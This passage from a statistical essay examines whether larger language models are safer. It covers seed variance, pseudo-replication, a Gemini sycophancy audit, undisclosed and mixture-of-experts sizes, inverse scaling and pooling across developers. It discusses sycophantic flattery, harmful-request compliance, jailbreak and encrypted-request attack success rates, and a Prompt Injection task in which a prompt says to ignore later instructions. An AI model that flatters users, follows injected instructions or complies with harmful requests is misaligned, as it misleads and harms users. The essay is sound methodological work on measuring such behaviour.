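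Part of the scatter in scores comes from the random seed used in training, which sets a model's starting values and usually the order of its training data. If the scores of runs that differ only in the seed had a standard deviation of 2 points at each size, the difference between two sizes trained once each would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points from the seeds alone.

A released family has one run per size, so its scores cannot separate the effect of the seed from lasting differences between the models. Separating them takes several runs of the same size and recipe, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between seeds. Its 95% interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Repeated training is also affordable mainly for small models, whose spread may not match that of large ones.

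Error bars calculated from prompts leave all of this out. They reflect only how precisely a benchmark has measured one particular set of trained models, so they are right for choosing between two existing models but too narrow for claims about the effect of size.

### Thousands of responses, a few models

Pseudo-replication means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent observations. In a study of model size, the independent observations are the models. A thousand responses from one model are repeated measurements of that model, and they all share any effects particular to its training run and recipe.

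If two models have violation rates of 50% and 55%, each measured on 4,000 prompts, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors. That puts p far below 0.001, so the two models almost certainly differ on prompts of this kind. But with enough prompts, any two models that differ at all will give a result like this. The same two rates would be just as significant if the models were the same size and differed only in their random seeds.

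A regression on individual responses avoids the error if it includes a random intercept for each model, which is a shift shared by all of that model's responses. The care-robot study's main analysis used one violation rate for each of the 45 models and found a size effect 4.16 standard errors from zero. Its second analysis used all 12,150 responses, with a random intercept for each model, and found an effect of 4.06 standard errors. The second analysis had 270 times as many rows but gave no stronger evidence of a size effect. Without the random intercepts, it would have treated each response as independent evidence and given a much smaller p-value.

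### The Gemini sycophancy audit

Keough's audit shows how much a test on responses can differ from a test on models. He gave eight Gemini variants from three generations 350 prompts that pressed them to agree with false claims, approve of bad conduct or praise the user. Each variant answered with no special instructions, with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and with a longer reasoning procedure. Including some repeated runs, this produced 8,830 responses, which Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview graded for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5.

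Google sells Gemini in tiers, with Flash-Lite at the bottom, Flash in the middle and Pro at the top. Keough treats Pro as the larger model and asks whether it is safer. The table gives the average sycophancy scores. The two Flash-Lite scores are calculated from his averages for the other models and for each generation as a whole.

| Generation | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | about 1.43 | 1.43 | none |
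| 2.5 | about 1.84 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| 3.0 | none | 1.53 | 1.42 (Preview) and 1.50 (Low) |

In generation 2.5, Pro scored 0.23 worse than Flash, which Keough calls inverse scaling. In generation 3.0, the two Pro variants together scored 0.06 better than Flash, which he describes as a return to standard scaling. Both differences have p-values below 0.001, but the first compares only two models and the second only three. The p-values are evidence that these particular models behave differently on prompts like these, but they provide almost no evidence about whether size is the reason.

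The table also weakens the evidence for a trend within generation 2.5, because sycophancy is lowest in the middle tier, Flash. Comparing Flash with Flash-Lite, the lowest tier, would have suggested that larger models are safer, even though the example of inverse scaling comes from this same generation.

Keough also tested whether the gap between Pro and Flash changed across generations (an interaction). The first version of the paper ran this test on all three generations and reported F(2, 8824) = 5.24, with p = 0.022. But generation 2.0 had no Pro model, so it had no gap to compare. This makes the fit rank-deficient, meaning that the data cannot determine all of its coefficients, though statistical software will often print a result anyway. The reported p-value suggests that this happened here. An F of 5.24 gives p = 0.005 with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.022 with one, and only one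 remains when one of the six combinations of generation and tier is empty.

In the second version, Keough explains the mistake and repeats the test on only generations 2.5 and 3.0, which gives F(1, 6486) = 18.29 and p = 0.00002. He notes that the corrected test is stronger and does not change his conclusion.

The corrected test can be estimated, but it still counts each response as a separate observation. It uses all 6,490 responses from the two generations, so it must include Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the comparison of averages leaves out. Testing the same interaction with one average per model leaves two degrees of freedom, because there are six models in four groups, and gives a p-value of about 0.2. The p-value is rough because it uses rounded averages and an inferred one, but it stays above 0.1 under any plausible rounding. The six models are therefore compatible with no change in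 the effect of tier between generations.

Keough does correct for another kind of dependence. The same 350 prompts recur across all variants and conditions, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.15, so the 8,830 responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. He says his published intervals are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. This correction matters for the precision of the averages, but it deals only with the prompts, and there would still be only eight models if every response were independent.

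The reversal in generation 3.0 also depends on the type of prompt. The prompts that produce the most sycophancy are those in which users demand praise for their intellect or abilities and the models have no special instructions. On these prompts, the generation 3.0 averages were 2.64 for Flash, 3.19 for Pro Preview and 3.29 for Pro Low. Pro was also the worst in generation 2.5, at 4.15 against 3.66 for Flash.

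The judge is another reason to doubt a gap as small as 0.06. When Keough compared the Gemini judge with DeepSeek V3 on a sample of responses, the Gemini judge scored the two Pro variants of generation 3.0 about half a point higher, but in a later batch of 200 responses from Gemini 3.0 Flash, the two judges differed by only 0.02. He attributes the discrepancy to uncontrolled differences between the batches. If it reflects the models instead, DeepSeek would have found a much larger advantage for Pro. Either way, the uncertainty from the judge is several times the gap. The judge is also Pro Preview, the model with the best score in the audit. Keough acknowledges this conflict and says his data cannot resolve it.

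Keough suggests that a change in how Google trains its models might explain the reversal, though he says he cannot confirm it. This explanation is plausible, but two generations with one or two Pro variants each are too few to distinguish the effect of a training change from chance or an effect of size.

### Sizes that developers do not publish

The audit has no parameter counts because Google does not publish them for these models. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the sizes of their main commercial models secret. A researcher including such models in a size trend must either use the product tier as a substitute or guess their parameter counts.

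Numbering the tiers 1, 2 and 3 assumes that each step is equally large. But Flash could be twice the size of Flash-Lite while Pro is ten times the size of Flash, and the sizes behind the names may change with each generation. A slope per tier therefore can't be converted into a slope per tenfold increase in size, or compared with the slope from a family whose sizes are known. Using only the order of the tiers is safer, but it still assumes that a more expensive product is a larger model. Tiers may also differ in how long the model reasons before answering or in how the developer trained it. Keough, for instance, suggests that Gemini 3.0 Flash may be distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model.

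Guessing model sizes can create a trend. Foster and colleagues compared size with average score, as marked by human experts, for 17 models. Fourteen had known sizes, from about 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Foster and colleagues assigned estimated sizes to the other three, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all 17 models, the correlation between size and score was 0.56 (p = 0.019), and the rank correlation was 0.68 (p = 0.003). When they removed these three models, no correlation between size and any measure of answer quality was significant at the 5% level. They conclude that the trend depends on including the three models and on the sizes they assigned.

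Having fewer models is only part of the explanation. The correlation must also have weakened, because with 14 models any correlation above 0.53 is significant at the 5% level, and 0.56 would still have passed. The three commercial models had the three highest scores in the test, so giving them large sizes would produce an upward trend even if size had nothing to do with their scores. Using a rank correlation would not fix this, because it is the same for any guessed sizes that put the models in the same order.

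Size may still affect literary analysis. The 14 remaining models include two base models, which have had no post-training and scored close to zero. One of them, DeepSeek V3 Base, scored 2.7%, while the post-trained DeepSeek V3 scored 40.5%. Both have 671 billion parameters. In a sample of 14, a 38-point gap between models of equal size could hide a considerable size effect.

### Total and active parameters

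Even a published size can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it has two parameter counts. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation each piece of text takes. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest open-weight model in the care-robot study, has 685 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. On a log scale, the two counts are 1.27 decades apart, which is nearly the whole size range of the Gemma 3 family.

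Measuring size by active instead of total parameters moves DeepSeek V3.2 from the far right of the plot, where it has the most leverage, to the left of a 70B Llama model. The study's correlation between size and violation rate covers 46 models, including this one. Its regression avoided the problem because it left out families with only one member, including DeepSeek.

Switching from total to active parameters can change the slope because the ratio between the two counts varies across models. If the ratio were constant, the switch would move every point sideways by the same distance and leave the slope unchanged. The gap between the counts is 1.03 decades for Qwen3 235B A22B, whose name gives its 22 billion active parameters, and 0.81 decades for Gemma 4 26B A4B. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every word, so it has no gap.

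Families that mix dense and mixture-of-experts models are the most sensitive to whether size is measured by total or active parameters. Gemma 4 31B is dense, and it is only 0.08 decades larger than Gemma 4 26B A4B by total parameters but 0.89 decades larger by active parameters. If the two models' scores differed by 5 points, the slope would be 65 points per decade using total parameters and 5.6 using active parameters. Similarly, the language gap that Gautam and colleagues measured in Qwen3.5 models follows size closely under one measure and hardly at all under the other.

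A model's total parameter count may matter more for what it can store, and its active parameter count for how much processing it applies to a request, but it isn't clear which of these affects safety. A size trend is therefore more convincing if it holds with both counts than if it holds with only one.

### How errors in size change the slope

Least squares assumes that the sizes are exact and that only the scores contain errors. When the sizes contain errors too, the fitted line tends to be too flat, an effect known as attenuation. If the errors are random and unrelated to the true sizes or the scores, then with many models

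fitted slope ≈ true slope × V_size / (V_size + V_error)

where V_size is the variance of the true log sizes and V_error is the variance of the errors in them. The errors spread the points out sideways without changing their scores, so the same rise in score extends over a longer horizontal distance.

Suppose the true log sizes have a standard deviation of 0.6 decades, and the recorded sizes are typically wrong by a factor of two, which is 0.3 decades. The true slope is then multiplied by 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09), or 0.8, so a slope of 10 points per decade would appear as 8. If the sizes were typically wrong by a factor of four, the multiplier would be 0.5 and the slope would appear as 5. Adding more models would make the fitted slope more precise but would not remove this bias.

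With only a few models, the formula is a poor guide to how an error changes a particular line, because it describes the average over many possible errors and a family of four has just one set of them. Doubling one model's recorded size, for example, can raise or lower the slope, depending on which model it is. In the Gemma 3 example from *SSP-Bench*, the slope is 6.8 points per decade. If someone had recorded the 1B model as 2B, the slope would have been 8.4, because the same difference in unsafe rates would have covered a shorter range of sizes. Recording the 27B model as 54B would have lengthened the range and reduced the slope to 5.5.

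If four models have the Gemma 3 sizes and scores exactly on a sloping line, adding an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 decades to each log size makes the fitted line flatter than the true one in most cases, but steeper in about 28% of them. A researcher therefore can't assume that uncertain sizes make a reported slope conservative.

The assumption that errors are unrelated to the scores is also doubtful for commercial models. People who estimate an undisclosed size may consider how capable the model seems or how much it costs. Such guesses will tend to be too high for models that do unusually well for their size and too low for those that do badly. If safety scores rise with capability, the error makes the safest models appear larger than they are and the least safe appear smaller, which can produce an upward slope even when size has no effect. Adding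 more models with sizes guessed this way would make the false trend look more certain.

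## When the relation with size is not a straight line

The standard errors and intervals so far assume that the true relation between log size and score is a straight line. If it bends, the fitted slope depends on which sizes the developer released. Suppose a family has models at 1B, 3.2B, 10B, 32B and 100B, evenly spaced in log size, and they answer 60%, 50%, 45%, 55% and 70% of a benchmark's prompts safely.

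| Models in the fit | Slope (points per decade) |
|---|---|
| The three smallest | −15 |
| The three largest | +25 |
| All five | +5 |

A researcher with only the three smallest models would correctly report that safety falls with size in that group, and one with only the three largest would correctly report that it rises. The slope of 5 describes no part of the range well. The residuals are +9, −3.5, −11, −3.5 and +9, and this pattern of positive, negative, then positive usually indicates a bend. More prompts would not shrink these residuals, because they come from fitting a straight line to a curved relation rather than from noise.

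This family falls and then rises. Real scores can also rise and then fall, flatten near a limit, or change abruptly at some size.

### Floors and ceilings

A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a trend must flatten as it nears either limit. This probably explains part of why the Qwen2.5 instruct models made most of their gain on M-ALERT between the two smallest sizes. The Gemma 2 instruct models had almost no room to improve on M-ALERT, so their nearly flat slope is weak evidence that size makes no difference.

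The same models can show very different size trends on an easy test and a hard one. *S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored chat models on 1,000 English prompts of its own and on AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests. Between Qwen 1.8B and Qwen 14B, the share of safe answers rose from 47.6% to 73.5% on the new prompts, but only from 93.7% to 99.8% on AdvBench. Per tenfold increase in model size, that is a rise of 29 percentage points on the new prompts and 7 on AdvBench.

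The logit transform is the standard remedy. It replaces a share p with

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which has no upper or lower limit. One unit is worth about 25 points when p is near 50% but only about 5 points when p is near 95%. If a family's logit rises by 2 per decade from a starting score of 50%, its scores are 50%, 88% and 98% at 1B, 10B and 100B. These flatten sharply in points but are perfectly straight in logits. The transform can therefore show whether a ceiling alone would explain the flattening.

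The logit transform also magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. In logits, the Qwen gain is 3.6 on AdvBench and 1.1 on the harder prompts, which reverses the comparison. But the AdvBench figure comes from 33 unsafe answers at 1.8B and only one at 14B. A second unsafe answer at 14B would cut the gain to 2.9, and none would make it infinite. Logistic regression on the counts of safe and unsafe answers avoids infinite values and gives extreme scores less weight.

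The logit transform also assumes that the ceiling is 100%. If the judge wrongly marks 3% of safe answers as unsafe, a perfect model scores 97%, and the logits will flatten as scores approach 97%. The transform can't straighten a trend that changes direction, because it keeps scores in the same order.

### Small models that cannot do the harm

To give a harmful answer, a model must be able to produce one and willing to do so. Its violation rate is therefore the share of requests it is able to fulfil, multiplied by the share of those that it agrees to fulfil. Suppose that ability rises with size from 10% to 50% to 90%, while willingness falls from 80% to 50% to 20%. The violation rates are 8%, 25% and 18%. Ability and willingness each change steadily, but the violation rate rises and then falls. The smallest model has the best score and the worst intentions. (Separating the two takes a measure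 of ability as well as one of safety.)

When Yuan and colleagues translated their prompts into other languages, ChatGLM3-6B had the highest safety score in Korean. They found that many of its Korean answers were irrelevant or repetitive, and concluded that limited skill in a language may prevent harmful content by accident.

Another likely case is in their attack tests, one of which encrypts the harmful request so that the model has to decode it before it can comply. In English, this attack succeeded against Qwen 0.4% of the time at 1.8B, 0.1% at 14B and 7.2% at 72B. The rates for GPT-4o and Baidu's ErnieBot 4.0 were 15.2% and 22.0%, and Yuan and colleagues note that success tends to rise with general ability. The near-zero rates of the two smaller Qwen models don't show that they would refuse the request if they could read it. A line through the three Qwen rates would also suggest a gradual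 increase, although the whole increase came between 14B and 72B.

### Does safety fall beyond a threshold?

Yuan and colleagues also looked for a relation between size and safety in ten models from the Qwen, Vicuna and LLaMA-2 families, using the English prompts without attacks. In all three families, the safety score first rose with size and then fell for the largest model. They concluded that once a family passes some threshold of size or ability, further growth may not improve safety and may even reduce it.

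A rise followed by a fall takes at least three sizes, so the ten models must divide into two families of three and one of four. If size had no effect, three scores would rise and then fall one time in 3, and four scores would rise twice and then fall one time in 8. All three families would do so by chance only one time in 72, so pure noise is an unlikely explanation. But safety might also rise with size and then level off. In that case, the last step would be equally likely to go up or down, and all three families would end with a fall one time in 8.

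Of the two falls with published scores, LLaMA-2's is clearer. Its score drops from 85.1% at 13B to 77.2% at 70B, or 4.5 standard errors of the difference if the sampling errors are independent, so those two models almost certainly differ on prompts of this kind. Qwen's score drops from 73.5% at 14B to 71.5% at 72B, which is about one standard error. The judge is another reason to doubt Qwen's fall, since its balanced accuracy on English answers was 88% and Yuan and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Qwen 14B, the model at the peak.

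Neither fall is consistent across the other tests in the same paper. On the Chinese versions of the prompts, Qwen keeps improving, from 60.5% at 1.8B to 66.5% at 14B and 73.1% at 72B. Under ten kinds of attack, the 70B LLaMA-2 model is safer than the 13B model, with an average attack success rate of 21.8% compared with 34.4%. Most of that gap comes from one attack, which succeeded 83.9% of the time at 13B and 1.6% at 70B. If there is a threshold, it depends on the language and style of the prompts as well as on size.

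The location of a peak is also uncertain. LLaMA-2 has chat models at 7B, 13B and 70B, so if the scores peak at 13B, the true maximum could be anywhere between 7B and 70B, a tenfold range. A line with one sharp break has four quantities to fit (a height, two slopes and the position of the break), so three or four models leave no degrees of freedom to test it.

*SafeRBench* covers more sizes. It tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful queries and combined ten measures of their reasoning and answers into an overall safety score. It reports steady gains with size in Qwen3 and DeepSeek, but adds in the same passage that models become too eager to help beyond "a certain capacity threshold". The last column below gives the slope between adjacent sizes, measured as the change in score per decade (tenfold increase) in size.

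| Qwen3 model | Overall safety score | Slope from the previous size (points per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.1 | |
| 1.7B | 54.1 | +38 |
| 4B | 64.6 | +28 |
| 8B | 66.6 | +7 |
| 14B | 71.0 | +18 |
| 32B | 69.8 | −3 |
| 235B | 54.0 | −18 |

The slopes between models of adjacent size show where a trend changes, which a single fitted slope hides. Here, most of the gain comes below 4B, and the only large drop is at the largest model. A line fitted to the first six models rises 19 points per tenfold increase in size, and adding the 235B model reduces that to 6.

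Adjacent slopes are noisy because each uses only two scores. The standard error of a slope is √2 × σ divided by the distance between the two sizes in decades. If σ is 2 points and the size doubles, the standard error is 9 points per decade. Neighbouring slopes also share a model, so an error in that model's score raises one slope and lowers the other. If Qwen3 8B had scored 2 points higher, the slopes on either side would have been 13 and 10 instead of 7 and 18. The apparent slowdown and recovery around 8B could therefore easily be noise.

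The fall at 235B is too large for that. This model gave no explicit refusal to 80% of the queries, compared with 46% for the 32B model. *SafeRBench* attributes this to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a malicious request as if it had a legitimate purpose. Turning on written reasoning also made this model's answers riskier, whereas it lowered the risk for the mid-sized models. So Qwen3 235B does behave differently, but it is the only model above the supposed threshold.

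Size is a doubtful explanation for Qwen3 235B's score of 54. The model is a mixture of experts with 22B active parameters, which puts it between the 14B and 32B models by active size. Those models score about 70, so no threshold in active size can explain the 54. Qwen3 30B, also a mixture of experts, has only 3B active parameters and the highest score of all 19 models, 76.4. The largest DeepSeek-R1 model, with 671B parameters, scores 51.4, the best in its series, while the next largest, at 70B, scores 42.3. A size threshold would therefore have to apply to one developer and not the other. Something particular to the training of Qwen3 235B would explain the results equally well.

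### Trends that reversed when larger models arrived

The best-known reversals went the other way, from worsening with size to improving. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had expected this if models learn false answers from human text, because a model can't repeat a misconception it hasn't learned. They suggested that fine-tuning models to do something other than imitate web text was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than scaling alone.

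A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, then invited people to submit more tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. Choosing the clearest trends out of 99 can exaggerate them, so the organisers also ran the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the contestants could not access. For most of the winning tasks, the decline held in the majority of model series.

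*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540B parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Scores still declined steadily on only four tasks. On six they fell and then rose again, and on one they improved throughout. The paper also lists TruthfulQA among earlier examples of U-shaped scaling from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The 2021 finding was accurate for the models of its time but did not hold for larger ones.

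Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In Hindsight Neglect, for instance, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds and payoffs. The good bets win and the bad ones lose in the worked examples, but the outcome goes against the odds in the final question. A small model can do little more than guess. A medium-sized model may learn to judge by the outcome, which gives the wrong answer, and a large one can work out the expected value. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues count GPT-4's result on this task among the later reversals.

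All six U-shapes come from the same four PaLM models, with 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B parameters, so they are not independent confirmations. The 1B model trained on 40 billion tokens (word pieces), and the published compute figures imply that the 540B model trained on about 20 times as many. The left side of each U therefore reflects more training text as well as more parameters. On some tasks, such as Modus Tollens, a test of logical inference, the largest model still did no better than the smallest, or did worse.

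The shape of the trend also changed with the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, the trends for the four tasks where scores had fallen with size became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included written reasoning steps, scores on several tasks rose steadily with size.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. McKenzie and colleagues found this in the contest's Prompt Injection task, in which the prompt tells the model to ignore any later instructions and then includes one. They conclude that even the direction of a trend among smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

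### Why a few models cannot settle the shape

The simplest curve that can turn around is a quadratic:

score = a + b × x + c × x²

where x is the log size. A positive c gives a U, a negative c gives a peak, and c = 0 gives a straight line. With three quantities to fit, a quadratic passes exactly through any three points, so three models provide no test of it. In the invented family, the quadratic through the three smallest models predicts a score of 50% at 100B, and the straight line through them predicts 29%. The quadratic fits these three models perfectly and the line does not, but the actual score at 100B is 70%.

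A quadratic fitted to four models leaves one degree of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7. For the four Gemma 3 unsafe rates from *SSP-Bench*, the fitted curve has c = −0.9, which is almost straight, but the interval is −0.9 ± 84. At either end of the interval, the middle of the curve would lie about 43 points above or below a straight line between the curve's ends. The four rates don't look that curved, but the interval includes such curves, so a close fit to four models is no evidence that the relation is straight.

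With all five invented scores, c is 18.6 and its interval runs from 10.8 to 26.3, so five models can be enough to detect a bend if it is strong and the scatter is small. They are not enough to identify the kind of bend. Two straight lines that meet at 10B, as a threshold would produce, fit about as well as the smooth quadratic, and both typically miss the scores by about one point. At 316B, about three times the size of the largest model, the broken line predicts 82% and the quadratic 96%. At 1,000B, the predictions are 95% and an impossible 131%.

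Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that this problem persists with far more data. They study scaling laws, which are curves that predict a language model's error on unseen text from its size, training data or compute. A common form is

error = E + A × compute^(−α)

where E, A and α are the quantities to fit. They generated ten artificial points over four decades of compute, with 2% noise, and found two curves whose overall misfit differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves disagreed by a factor of 75 about how much compute it takes to reach a given error. This is a deliberately hard case, because they built a bend into the data so that several curves would fit well.

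Mlodozeniec and Frei then fitted a five-parameter curve to each of four real datasets, which had 81 to 149 training runs each. For each dataset, they ran a standard fitting procedure and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as its result. At the same distance beyond the data, the compute estimates from those curves differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure can stop short of the best fit. Its misfit was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

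A straight line doesn't have that second problem, because least squares finds the single best line exactly. But curves of different shapes that fit the data well can still diverge beyond it, and a model family has only three to eight points, while these datasets had at least 81. The factors of 14 to 146 apply 2.5 orders of magnitude beyond the data, and the fits would usually diverge less over a shorter extrapolation.

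## Pooling models from several developers

One developer's family has too few models to estimate a slope reliably, let alone the shape of the relation with size. Combining several developers' families gives more points, but how much this helps depends on what the developers have in common. Researchers choose among four regressions that make different assumptions about what the developers share. The example below uses invented violation rates for three developers with three models each.

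| Developer | Sizes | Violation rates (%) | Slope (points per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1B, 3.2B, 10B | 13, 10, 7 | −6 |
| B | 3.2B, 10B, 32B | 20, 18, 16 | −4 |
| C | 10B, 32B, 100B | 27, 26, 25 | −2 |

### One line for all models

The simplest regression ignores who made each model:

score = a + b × x + error

where x is the log size. It assumes that developers differ only in the sizes of their models. For the nine invented models, the fitted slope is +6 points per decade, so larger models look less safe. Yet every developer's own models become safer with size.

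This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The three developers' 10B models have violation rates of 7%, 18% and 27%. Developer C is less safe than A at the same size and also makes larger models, so the difference between the companies appears in the line as an effect of size.

The slope of the single line is a weighted average of the slope between developers and the average slope within them. In the example, a line through the three developers' average sizes and rates rises by 16 points per decade, while the average slope within developers is −4. The weights are the shares of Sxx, the spread of the log sizes, that lie between and within developers. Each share is one half here, so the single line's slope is (16 − 4)/2 = 6. A single line is therefore most misleading when each developer's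 models are close together in size but the developers' typical sizes are far apart.

The line is still a fair way to predict the violation rate of a model from this group when only its size is known, and it predicts a higher rate for larger models. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the line that Developer A's next model will be less safe if it is larger.

### Separate lines, fixed effects and random slopes

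The opposite extreme gives each developer j its own height and its own slope:

score = aⱼ + bⱼ × x + error

This regression assumes nothing about how the slopes relate to each other, and it recovers −6, −4 and −2. But each slope is still uncertain because it is estimated from only a few models. Fitting all the lines in one regression helps somewhat if the scatter around the line is the same for every developer. With six developers and four models each, the estimate of the scatter then has 12 degrees of freedom instead of two. The multiplier for a 95% interval falls from 4.30 to 2.18, which makes the interval roughly half as wide.

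A compromise is to keep the separate heights but fit a shared slope:

score = aⱼ + b × x + error

The constant aⱼ is a developer fixed effect. Fitting this regression is equivalent to subtracting each developer's average size and average score from its models' values and fitting one line to the differences. Anything that shifts all of a developer's scores equally, such as a stricter refusal policy, does not affect the shared slope. This slope is an average of the developers' own slopes, weighted by each family's Sxx, and is −4 in the example. A developer with one model has no weight. A family that spans two decades has four times the weight of one that spans a single decade with the same number of evenly spaced models.

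Pooling six developers, each with four models at the Gemma 3 sizes, would reduce the half-width of the 95% interval from 4.0 s for one family to 0.8 s, where s is the estimated scatter. But the pooled interval is only right if all six developers have the same true slope.

The fourth regression lets the slopes differ but assumes that they come from a common distribution:

score = aⱼ + (β + vⱼ) × x + error

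β is the average slope across developers, and vⱼ is the amount by which developer j departs from it. This departure is a random effect, usually with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is τ. The researcher estimates β and τ along with everything else. The invented scores lie exactly on their lines, so β is −4 and τ is 2.

Fixed effects and random slopes can give very different standard errors. Suppose six developers' slopes each have a standard error of 2 points per tenfold increase in model size, and the true slopes have a standard deviation of 3. The shared slope in a fixed-effects regression then has a standard error of 2/√6, or 0.8. The average slope for developers in general has a standard error of √((2² + 3²)/6), or 1.5, because another six developers would have had different true slopes. The smaller figure applies to claims about the average of these six, and the larger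 one to claims about what happens when AI companies scale up their models.

Even a well-estimated average slope may poorly predict the next developer's slope. If the average slope is 2 and τ is 3, about a quarter of developers have a negative slope.

Many analysts treat the constants aⱼ as random effects too. This assumes that a developer's general safety level is unrelated to the sizes of its models, which is false in the invented example. When the assumption fails, differences between developers bias the slope again, especially if each family has few models and noisy scores.

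### Common slopes in practice

*VMDT*, the trustworthiness benchmark for video models, tested 19 models that answer questions about videos and compared them both within families and across the whole set. Within a family, accuracy on hallucination questions rose with every step in size, with one exception. Larger models in the same family were also significantly more robust to subtly altered videos (p = 0.034). But gender and age stereotypes tended to worsen with size.

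In the privacy test, larger models were better at guessing where a driving video was filmed, with a correlation of 0.544 (p = 0.016). These figures match an ordinary correlation across all 19 models, without the class constants used for the robustness result. The 19 include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest location scores and whose developers do not publish their sizes. The correlation may therefore reflect differences between companies, or the sizes assumed for these models. The robustness result avoids the problem of company differences because it compares models within the same class, although each class constant uses up a degree of freedom and a class with one model adds nothing to the slope estimate.

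*VMDT* reports no correlation between model size and safety, and concludes that other factors determine how safe these models are. It also finds that every open model produces harmful content much more often than the closed models do. If the correlation was also calculated across all models, its absence is weak evidence about whether safety changes with size within either group, because a gap between companies can offset a trend or add enough scatter to hide it.

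Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, apply fixed effects to a much larger sample, though they study capability instead of safety. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measure scale by training compute, which they calculate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Their regression is

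logit(score) = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + period constant + developer constant + error

| Sample | Models | Slope (logits per tenfold increase in compute) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Major developers, below median compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| Major developers, above median compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The developer constants are large. In the full sample, Microsoft's is 1.41 logits above that of small developers, which is as large as the regression's estimated effect of a 60-fold increase in compute. Someone who fits a single line through all the models could easily mistake such differences for an effect of scale.

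Even with developer constants, a company's models differ in more than scale. Mertens and colleagues find that, after allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Fixed effects cannot remove this scatter, which also affects a line fitted through three or four models from one developer.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the shared slope for major developers averages over two different slopes. A tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's score from 50% to 75% with the steeper slope and to 61% with the shallower one. The logit scale already accounts for the ceiling at 100%, so the ceiling doesn't explain the difference. If the two slope estimates are independent, they differ by 2.4 standard errors.

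The two halves also differ in their mix of developers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear only in the upper half. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of compute for 16 models, mainly large proprietary ones, and errors in those estimates would tend to flatten the upper slope. They repeated their main analysis without these models and found similar patterns overall.

### Standard errors when there are few developers

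The standard errors in that table are clustered by developer. Ordinary standard errors assume that the errors of all 61 models are independent, but clustered ones allow the errors of models from the same developer to be correlated. They are calculated from how much the evidence for the slope varies between developers. In the simplest case, where every family has the same sizes, this amounts to fitting a slope for each developer and dividing the standard deviation of those slopes by the square root of the number of developers.

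The sample size is then the number of developers, regardless of how many models each one has. A standard deviation calculated from a few slopes is unreliable, just as the scatter of a few models is. Even in the simplest case, with the usual small-sample correction, an interval of ±1.96 clustered standard errors covers the true slope 91% of the time with eight developers and 86% with four. Coverage is usually worse when some developers have many more models than others.

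The lower half of the sample apparently has seven developers and the upper half ten. A t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are developers gives 95% intervals of 0.51 to 1.68 for models below median compute and 0.20 to 0.73 for models above it. The intervals overlap slightly, and although the difference is still likely to be real, it is less certain than you would expect from 61 models in each half.

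### How much slopes vary

Estimating τ, the spread of the true slopes, takes even more data than estimating their average. In the largest attempt, *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face. The leaderboard has six capability benchmarks, and each observation is one model's score on one of them. Hardy and colleagues let the slope on log₁₀(size) vary with the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who uploaded it, how it was tuned and deployed, and the combinations of these.

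The standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of the average slope. If slopes follow a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative even though the average is clearly positive. Hardy and colleagues conclude that a single average scaling law for these scores would be misleading.

The 94% combines several sources of variation, so it does not measure the spread across developers. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the variance in slopes, between contributors for 17%, between architectures for 13% and between types of deployment for 3%. Combinations of these factors account for the remaining 37%. The contributors' share alone corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.17 × 94%, or 39% of the average slope. Contributors are also not the same as developers, because many of them upload modified versions of other companies' models.

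These estimates depend on technical choices. The main analysis assumes that a contributor's slope is unrelated to its models' scores at the starting point of the size scale. When Hardy and colleagues dropped this assumption, the variance of the contributors' slopes rose from 17.8 to 38.5. The fit, which used 878 groups of contributors, was also singular, a sign that the data could not determine all the variances, so they kept the simpler version.

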